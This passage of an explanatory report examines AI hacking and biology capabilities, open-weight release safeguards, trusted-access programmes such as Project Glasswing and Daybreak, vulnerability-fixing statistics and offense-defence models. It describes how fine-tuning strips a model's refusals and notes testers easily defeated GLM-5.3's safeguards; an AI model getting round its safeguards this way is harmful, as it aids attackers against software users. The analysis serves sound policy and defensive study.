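They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lost on the other three. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about the same. In hacking, gpt-oss scored below o3, and neither could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.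 According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the test was much harsher than counting how often the released model refuses. It also measured what the model could do once its refusals had failed completely, and OpenAI could release the model because those capabilities were not dangerous enough to prevent it. A developer whose model matches the best closed hacking models would not have that reassurance.

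Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their hacking exercises included no real zero-day vulnerabilities, their software tools were basic, and they did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But they gave the rival open-weight models no comparable training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

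They also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss and had not cut o4-mini's in this way. This is only weak evidence against more thorough filtering, because training on half of a large collection of biology papers still exposes a model to most of the important facts. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove nearly every relevant document.

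### What hosting companies can still control

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope. These sites can require users to register, limit some downloads to approved people and take down versions with the safeguards removed. They cannot recall copies already downloaded, and restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Developers can hide identifying marks in the weights to help trace such versions, but a determined user can remove the marks.

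Companies that run an open-weight model for paying customers can use classifiers, check identities, monitor accounts and ban people, just as the developer of a closed model can. This matters for the largest models, because few people can run one at home. GLM-5.3's weights take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold.

A cloud provider that rents out bare computers is less able to prevent misuse. It knows who pays the bill, but the customer chooses the software and can leave out every check. Criminals can also look for the least careful provider. As smaller models catch up with larger ones, fewer people need to rent computers at all.

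*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* identifies download sites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring. This description is probably right, but it is also convenient for Z.ai because it leaves much of the work after a release to other companies.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wanted to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, and that selected partners received the model first. Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, as does its plan to limit the most sensitive cyber functions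 to verified users.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Testers found the model's safeguards easy to defeat. In July, CAISI had described the previous model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed".

The delay gave Z.ai time to warn the owners of vulnerable software. The company claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But two weeks is shorter than the usual lag, and far too short for many power or water systems to install fixes. The delay also did not cover every version of the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article generally favourable to open weights, reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model.

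Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. That suggests a change in practice, though Wagner is hardly neutral, since Concordia later wrote the risk framework with Z.ai. OpenAI and Anthropic placed a more lasting restriction on their most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use.

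### Weaker hacking functions and withheld weights

By November 2026 other Chinese developers had gone further. According to the reporters Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before publishing it, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights.

Alibaba's choice keeps every safeguard in the table available unless somebody steals the weights. How well the other two choices hold up depends on how the developers weakened the models. If they left hacking material out of the training, the reduction in hacking ability might survive a lot of tampering. If they only trained the models to refuse, it probably won't. There is little basis for judging the reductions, because Ding and Anderson give no measurements of them before or after further training. Xiaojian Li,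 founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that stripping offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk.

Hacking knowledge is also harder to filter out of training data than biology. A coding assistant has to recognise security flaws to fix them, so much of the relevant text is useful for ordinary programming. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as hard to get right for such dual-use information, but safer than the available safeguards that developers add later.

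A model learns to hack from practice as well as from reading. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through practice on longer and more varied tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to build exploits rose more than Z.ai had intended. Deleting documents from the training data would not have prevented that. Leaving out the security exercises might have helped, but some of the skill may come from getting better at programming in general.

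### China's draft export rules

Chinese developers may soon face legal limits as well. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. Ding and Anderson describe one part of the proposal as a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The Commerce Ministry's stated concerns include technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code on its own, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

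Leading general-purpose models would fall under a licensing rule. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters would need a licence for a model's weights if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on some measure such as performance, usage or safety.

None of these conditions measures the ability to cause harm. GLM-5.3 has well under two trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations, so only a high ranking could have brought GLM-5.3 under the rule. Kimi K3 is above the size limit, although it was worse than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. The proposal also aims to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, which may explain why the conditions focus on technical leadership.

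The rule may also be less strict than it appears. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. The Commerce Ministry says these would let exporters proceed once they had registered the export. If the final version applies this arrangement to new open-weight releases, developers might have to do little more than register a powerful model before publishing it.

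Foreign customers could still use the most advanced models through websites and other online services, which would remain outside the restrictions, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. That would favour Alibaba's approach. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

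### What defenders would lose

Defenders use these models too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Investigating an attack often means examining the attacker's code, and a classifier may have trouble distinguishing this from planning an attack. Some defenders also hold data they cannot send to an outside company, so they need a model they can run themselves.

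Weakening a model's offensive abilities can also make it worse at defence. Security researchers routinely write working exploits for suspected flaws to help show that the flaws are real and decide which to fix first. A model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them may leave its users with a long list of suspected flaws and no easy way to rank them. Trusted access to the unweakened version would help only some of these users.

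Attackers have also benefited from open weights. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The case for limiting such models therefore depends on what attackers already have. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, removing hacking functions from a model of similar ability takes little away from criminals or defenders, because both can use GLM-5.3 instead.

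Withholding a new model's hacking functions matters more when the model would be clearly better at hacking than anything already public. Doing so could then lengthen the adaptation buffer, but only if every developer near the frontier does the same, because a single open release would end it. A column in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving cybersecurity. For hacking, this seems broadly right over several years, though not over a few months.

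The case for restriction is stronger in biology. Most users of a general-purpose model don't need detailed knowledge of how to enhance a pathogen, and vaccine researchers who do could apply for an unfiltered version. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, filtering out that knowledge has a much higher targetedness ratio than filtering out knowledge of software flaws. It could deny help to people without access to experts, though it would not stop the smaller number of well-funded groups that have their own.

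## Giving defenders access before everyone else

Trusted access, the arrangement that gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, usually begins when a developer tests a new model and judges one of its capabilities too dangerous for general release. The developer then gives the model to selected defenders, who search for flaws and report them to whoever can fix the software. It usually widens access as safeguards improve or rivals catch up.

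### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed these steps in 2026. In the company's own tests, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to prevent misuse, and it expected other models to gain the same skills soon.

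Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

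In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Partners can fix their own software, but open-source software is harder to fix because its maintainers are often volunteers and may not have asked for help. Anthropic scans these programs itself and passes suspected flaws to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce each flaw and judges how serious it is. A report then goes to the maintainers, who normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. Some reports skip the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked reports.

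### More than 10,000 flaws, far fewer known fixes

The first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The total covers flaws the partners found in their own systems, and Anthropic did not say how many of these anyone else had confirmed or how many the partners had fixed. Mozilla, one of a few partners that gave details, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

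Anthropic has published much more about its open-source scan, which is separate from the 10,000. By the same date, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (91%) were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

The counts for flaws of every severity run to November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures for reports and patches, and the later ones come from Anthropic's own dashboard (2026).

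| Open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009 of them. Only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through this review, which suggests that some 4,000 confirmed flaws were still waiting to be reported, though some were probably duplicates of known ones. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 reports without this review, so they may include false alarms.

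VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, fewer than the dashboard total of 629. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings. The dashboard total may include fixes that Anthropic has not yet marked in that list. VulnCheck also compares its 217 with all 37,966 suspected flaws, which is rather harsh because nobody had checked most of them. Even on Anthropic's figures, though, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

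Claude also seems to overrate how dangerous flaws are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. According to VulnCheck, attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the fixes may have arrived in time.

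### How long a head start has to be

Trusted access protects people only if defenders finish before attackers get a similar model. For a single flaw, the arithmetic is:

time to spare = lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

Suppose the lag is 150 days, close to the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and defenders need 30 days to find the flaw, 60 to write and test a fix, and 90 to get it installed. The time to spare is 150 − (30 + 60 + 90) = −30 days, so attackers would have a month to find the flaw and use it against anyone who had not yet installed the fix.

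A day saved on any step helps defenders equally, so it makes sense to start where days are easiest to save. The longest step usually has the most room for savings. Halving the time to find the flaw would still leave defenders 15 days behind, halving the time to fix it would bring them level, and halving the installation time would put them 15 days ahead. Even a model that found the flaw instantly would only bring them level, which is a problem for a programme that mainly offers a better way to find flaws.

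Defenders who get access late also get less of the head start. The organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June began at least 56 days after the launch. In the invented case, a defender joining then would have 94 days left and end up 86 days short. Anthropic said on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview on the Chrome exploit test less than three months later.

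The formula follows one flaw, whereas Glasswing found thousands at once. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched. Between the two dates in the table, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, clearing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. This overstates the backlog, since Anthropic misses some fixes and some reports don't need one. But several maintainers had already asked Anthropic by May to slow down, so for open-source software, fixing looks like the step to shorten first.

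Companies with paid engineers patch flaws faster. Users of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google had patched all 62 catalogued Chrome flaws that Anthropic found with a later, unreleased model and reported to the company.

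None of these counts shows whether users have installed the fixes. Anthropic's dashboard records when maintainers release a fix, and the company warns that users may not have applied it.

### Sharing the results but not the model

Anthropic widened access partly by giving customers the model's findings without direct access to the model. In August 2026 it began running Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside Claude Security. A business customer submits its code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. But a list of flaws would also help an attacker, so the risk depends heavily on whether customers scan only code they own.

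Direct access also widened on 6 October, when security professionals on paid plans became able to apply to the Cyber Verification Program for one of three levels of access. The levels cover Claude Mythos 5.1 as well as less capable models. Glasswing's members are moving into one of them, called Specialized Access. Access began with about 50 chosen organisations and now works more like a licensing system.

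Two days later Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which open-source projects can opt into. It sends its findings straight to the maintainers, which removes the queue at the outside firms. But VulnCheck objects that this leaves the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar set of schemes under the name Daybreak. One of them, Trusted Access for Cyber, vets people who want to use the company's models for security work. Individuals can verify their identity, organisations can apply on behalf of a team, and security companies can apply to a separate partner programme (jakubfras, *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*).

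In May 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster*. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could also use it for work such as analysing malicious software and checking patches. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI intended for authorised attacks that test a system's defences.

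The restricted model was only slightly better on CyberGym, a benchmark of security work, scoring 85.6% against 81.8%, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. It had a larger advantage on ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, where TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports 39.5% against 25.95%. On these results, defenders without special access are at a greater disadvantage in building exploits than in the work CyberGym tests.

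Patch the Planet, another part of Daybreak, deals more directly with the shortage of people to fix flaws. OpenAI founded it with the security company Trail of Bits, and more than 30 open-source projects have signed up, including Python and curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Trail of Bits engineers check each finding, remove duplicates, reassess its severity and help write a patch before passing the finished work to the maintainers. This shortens the time to fix in the formula and spares volunteers most of the sorting.

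It is hard to say whether Patch the Planet gets more flaws fixed than Glasswing. Many Daybreak findings were still confidential when The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* appeared, so outsiders had little to review. Anthropic's dashboard has gaps, but it gives critics some figures to examine.

### Who gets left out

A small company, a town council or a hospital abroad has little chance of being among the first defenders a developer selects. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and by June Anthropic had admitted just over 200 companies and governments. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

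The main reply is that most organisations depend on software written by others. If Microsoft fixes Windows, a council that uses it benefits without using the model itself. Security companies can also use a restricted model on their customers' behalf, and both developers are building partnerships for this. Access also reached beyond the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access.

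This reply works better for common software than for programs that a small organisation wrote for itself or bought from an obscure supplier. It also depends on the organisation installing the fix, and it leaves open who should choose the participants. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now holds powerful exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities. Anthropic has said that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such work. That seems right, but Anthropic was still choosing the participants when it expanded the programme in June.

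### What the developer gains

Trusted access is also good marketing. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is advertising the model's capabilities, and the defenders it selects may become paying customers. Anthropic's credits were for its own product, and it announced at launch the price participants would pay afterwards. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

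Anthropic has a fair reason for some of the secrecy, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents, and anyone can check the details against it once they are published. Anthropic therefore can't rewrite a finding afterwards without detection, but the hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious. The judgement of the software's maintainers is better evidence of that.

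### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Withholding a better model gives defenders little extra time if a free one can find the same flaws. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested small, cheap open-weight models on flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that they recovered much of the same analysis. Another security company, Vidoc, ran a second replication. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the two replications weakened the claim that only Mythos could do such work, but did not call its overall performance into question.

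However, AISLE had given its models the relevant code, and spotting a flaw in a short extract is far easier than finding it in a whole program. When the security company Semgrep gave models the entire file, none found the flaw, and when it gave them only the function that contained the flaw, none found it reliably. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* argues that AISLE's models succeeded because the prompts described how the flaw worked. One commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections out of 18, but also 12 false positives out of 18.

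AISLE then built a simple scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. *System Over Model* reports that the scanner, using very small models, repeatedly detected one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE built the scanner after that flaw was public, but it also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE sells expertise in building such systems, so it has a commercial reason to play down the model's importance. Even so, its second test is much better evidence than its first that cheap models can do some of this work.

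Anthropic concedes that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Attackers may therefore not need a new model to find the easier flaws, and defenders shouldn't wait for special access to start looking for them. Early access matters more for difficult flaws and for building exploits.

How much a scan finds also depends on the software being scanned. The first Mythos scan of curl reported five vulnerabilities, but the maintainers confirmed only one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, attributes the low number to years of relentless work on curl's security, so scans of other projects may well find more.

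In November OSS Scanner sent the project 45 more reports of vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses, so this was not a clean test of Mythos. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 reports as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the last would have created the vulnerability it described. Including the ordinary bugs, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, about the same share that reviewers had confirmed in Anthropic's May figures. But only 11% were vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standards, which they had recently raised. The maintainers had to read all 45 long reports, and most of the fixes took human work even when the scanner had suggested a patch. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings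 stay this trivial.

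## Finding and fixing software flaws when attackers have the same models

Once attackers can download a model that finds flaws as well as the defenders' model does, both sides can search the same programs. Defenders keep one advantage, which is that a single fix protects everyone who installs it. The size of that advantage depends on how many flaws a program contains, how much the two sides' findings overlap, and how quickly fixes reach users.

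### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth often favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a country that walls off half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go around the wall. Walling off the rest closes the gap, so the last stretch of wall adds far more protection than a stretch of the same length did at the start.

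Software has a similar gap, made up of the flaws that defenders have not yet found. Garfinkel and Dafoe express this in a formula:

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of flaws in a program. A and D are the numbers of flaws that the attackers and defenders, respectively, put in enough effort to find. S is the number of zero-day vulnerabilities the attackers can expect to hold. The "min" terms only prevent either side from finding more flaws than exist.

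Take an invented program with 1,000 flaws, which the two sides search independently.

| Situation | Defenders find | Attackers find | Flaws defenders miss | Flaws left to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers have good tools | 60% | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| Attackers start to catch up | 70% | 30% | 300 | 90 |
| Both sides have powerful tools | 95% | 60% | 50 | 30 |

At the start, attackers find 10% of the flaws, or 100, and defenders already know about 60 of those, which leaves 40 that attackers can use. When attackers find 30%, they have 90 usable flaws, even though defenders have improved as well, because the attackers' finds have tripled while the number of flaws that defenders miss has fallen by only a quarter. By the time defenders find 95%, attackers find 600 flaws but can use only 30 of them, fewer than at the start.

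If both sides always find the same share of the flaws, the number known only to attackers peaks when that share is 50%. Each side then finds 500 flaws, and defenders have missed 250 of those the attackers found. If both sides find 90%, the number known only to attackers falls to 90. More searching by both sides therefore weakens security until each finds half the flaws, and improves it after that.

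*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, objects that this result matters only if defenders invest. In the example, if attackers go from finding 10% of flaws to finding 60% while defenders stay at 60%, attackers end up with 240 flaws that defenders missed, instead of 40. Google may already find well over half the flaws in Chrome, while the maker of a hospital's booking system may have barely started looking.

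Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume, for simplicity, that each side's finds rise in proportion to its effort, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. The basic pattern held when they allowed for diminishing returns or for related discoveries. New flaws matter more, because defenders only get ahead in the long run if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

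### When both sides find the same flaws

Widely available AI makes attackers and defenders more likely to discover the same flaws. If a criminal and a software company run the same open-weight model on the same code, their findings will probably overlap heavily. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to produce more overlap than human searchers do, and they showed that overlap favours the defender. In the example with 70% and 30%, complete overlap would mean that defenders already knew about all 300 flaws the attackers found, leaving attackers with none instead of the 90 they would have if the discoveries were unrelated.

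This benefit depends on defenders repairing what they find. The formula treats a flaw as harmless once defenders discover it, but users are safe only after they install a fix. Suppose defenders find 950 of the 1,000 flaws and users have installed fixes for 380 of those, leaving 620 open to attack. If attackers find 600 flaws independently, they can expect 372 of them to be open. If defenders also found all 600 of those flaws, the expected number is 360, assuming defenders fixed flaws in no particular order. Finding the same flaws as attackers therefore helps defenders very little while most of the flaws they found remain unfixed.

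Attackers and defenders using the same model may also get different results, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and depend heavily on the software around it, often called a harness. Iozzo reports in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that a good harness closes most of the gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Opus on harder programs. An attacker with a better harness might find flaws that a defender using the same model missed.

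### Do flaws run out?

Defenders can get past the halfway point only if the supply of flaws is limited and their work uses it up. In the mid-2000s, Rescorla looked for signs of this in a public database of flaws (*Is finding security holes a good idea?*). If the supply was running down, people should have reported fewer flaws in a program as it aged. He found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0 or three other operating systems. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a program, reports declined strongly for only one of the four years he examined, 1999.

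Rescorla could not rule out that people would go on finding flaws at the same rate for a very long time. That would undermine the case for looking for them, because announcing a flaw also tells attackers about it. In his analysis, announcing a flaw reduces the expected harm only if:

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the probability that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. C_private is the harm from attackers using it in secret, and C_public is the harm after the announcement, when many attackers know about the flaw and many users have not yet installed the fix. If secret use does a quarter as much harm as public use, p has to be above 80%. If the supply of flaws were nearly endless, the chance that an attacker finds any particular one would be far lower.

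Ozment and Schechter responded in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD. They traced 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, to the version in which each first appeared. Of these, 87 were already there when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68% of all the old flaws by the end of the period.

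But progress was slow. Even among the old flaws that people did report, half remained undiscovered for at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers were also unusually careful about security. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may reflect a loss of interest. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people fixing flaws in Mozilla's software and Apache Tomcat changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a fall in fixes can mean that fewer people are working on them.

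A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, supports the optimistic view. It covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable. It also found that newer developers did not necessarily write safer code, so new flaws keep appearing as programs grow.

AI complicates this because a better search tool increases the number of flaws that anyone can find. The 68% estimate for OpenBSD relied on flaws people had reported by 2005. Mythos Preview has since found one there that all earlier searches had missed, as well as many flaws in Firefox. Suppose defenders have found 900 of 1,000 findable flaws, and a new model makes another 1,000 findable. Their share drops from 90% to 45%, back below the halfway point. Well-maintained programs such as curl may have fewer flaws left to find, at least until a better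 model arrives.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied a stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of the flaws after a year, but 40% over the full 14 years of data.

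With figures like these, Rescorla's condition would rarely hold, and a defender who fixes a flaw would seldom take one away from an attacker. But people usually stockpile flaws that they expect others to miss, so the overlap for ordinary flaws may be higher. The study also predates language models. Rescorla noted that if researchers always found flaws in a fixed order, someone else would soon find any flaw that its discoverer kept secret. Attackers and defenders who all use the same few models are closer to that situation than human researchers with different habits were.

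There is still little evidence on how often AI systems find the same flaws as other searchers. In a 2025 contest described below, AI systems found 18 real flaws in open-source software, and the software's maintainers independently found and fixed one of them at about the same time. That overlap is low, but the contest lasted less than a week. A better test would give the same model and the same code to several independent teams and count the flaws they had in common.

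If overlap does increase, announcing and fixing flaws becomes more worthwhile, because attackers would have found more of them anyway. But AI also raises the harm from public use in Rescorla's formula, since more attackers can use a flaw soon after its announcement. If public use did nine times as much harm as secret use, p, the chance that others would find the flaw anyway, would have to be above 90% for announcing it to be worthwhile. Defenders can lower that threshold by getting fixes to users faster.

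### What DARPA's contest showed about finding and repairing flaws

Before users are safe from a flaw, someone has to discover it, confirm that it is real, repair the code, release a new version, and get users to install it. The best public test of how much AI can do in the first three steps is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the August 2025 final in *SoK*. Seven teams entered automated systems that worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. Most were hand-written imitations of older flaws, so that the models could not have seen them in training.

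Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it fail. Typically, the system picked out suspicious code, discarded the weaker candidates, tried to produce an input that triggered the flaw, and then wrote and tested a repair. A maintainer can run the triggering input to confirm the flaw without having to trust the AI's explanation.

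Between them, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). On average, the systems submitted a patch within 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Some press reports give lower percentages for the final because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws.

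The results on real flaws were more mixed. The systems found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. They produced 11 patches, all for Java programs, according to CyberScoop. Six flaws are too few to conclude much about C, but much of the software in operating systems and network equipment is written in that language.

The contest was also easier than ordinary maintenance in that the organisers supplied working build tools and ready-made entry points for testing each program, which a neglected project may not have. But the systems used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

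### What $152 pays for

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* describes this as the average cost of finding and patching a flaw, but a task covered less work than that. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts demonstrating a flaw, patching it, judging an alert correctly, and linking related findings as separate tasks. Several teams could also succeed at the same task on the same flaw.

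The seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That estimate is too high for a single team, because the teams repeated much of the same work and some of the money went on real flaws rather than planted ones. Even $8,300 could be cheap for a serious flaw, since companies sometimes pay outside researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting one.

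None of these figures includes the maintainers' time. The contest rules penalised mistakes lightly. A team that got half its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its score for that challenge, and a team that got 60% wrong lost 13%. But each wrong report can take up a volunteer's evening, so a system tuned to win such a contest may send more doubtful reports than maintainers would want.

### Where fixes get stuck

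Maintainers already had a long queue of Anthropic's reports in 2026. AI can shorten the queue if each report includes an input that triggers the flaw, a reliable severity rating and a tested patch. But a patch that passes every test can still break something the tests don't cover, or clash with how the maintainers want the program to work, so somebody who knows the code has to read it. If AI multiplies the number of reports by ten and halves the time needed for each, the maintainers have five times as much work.

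A finished fix often waits for the next scheduled release. AI can help write and run tests, which may make developers more willing to release often. But they still have to avoid breaking the software for millions of users.

Installing the fix is often the slowest step, and the one AI has done least to speed up. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* cites Jennifer Roberts, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H, as saying that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Hospitals cannot easily switch off equipment that patients depend on, and they may need the manufacturer's approval before changing its software.

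Suppose a fix is ready on the day a closed model first makes a flaw easy to find, and open-weight models catch up eight months later, at the upper end of the recent lag. A hospital that needs 491 days to install the fix would remain vulnerable for about eight months after open-weight models caught up. The hospital needs help installing updates or separating vulnerable equipment from the rest of its network, which better flaw-finding models don't provide.

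### Turning fixes into attacks

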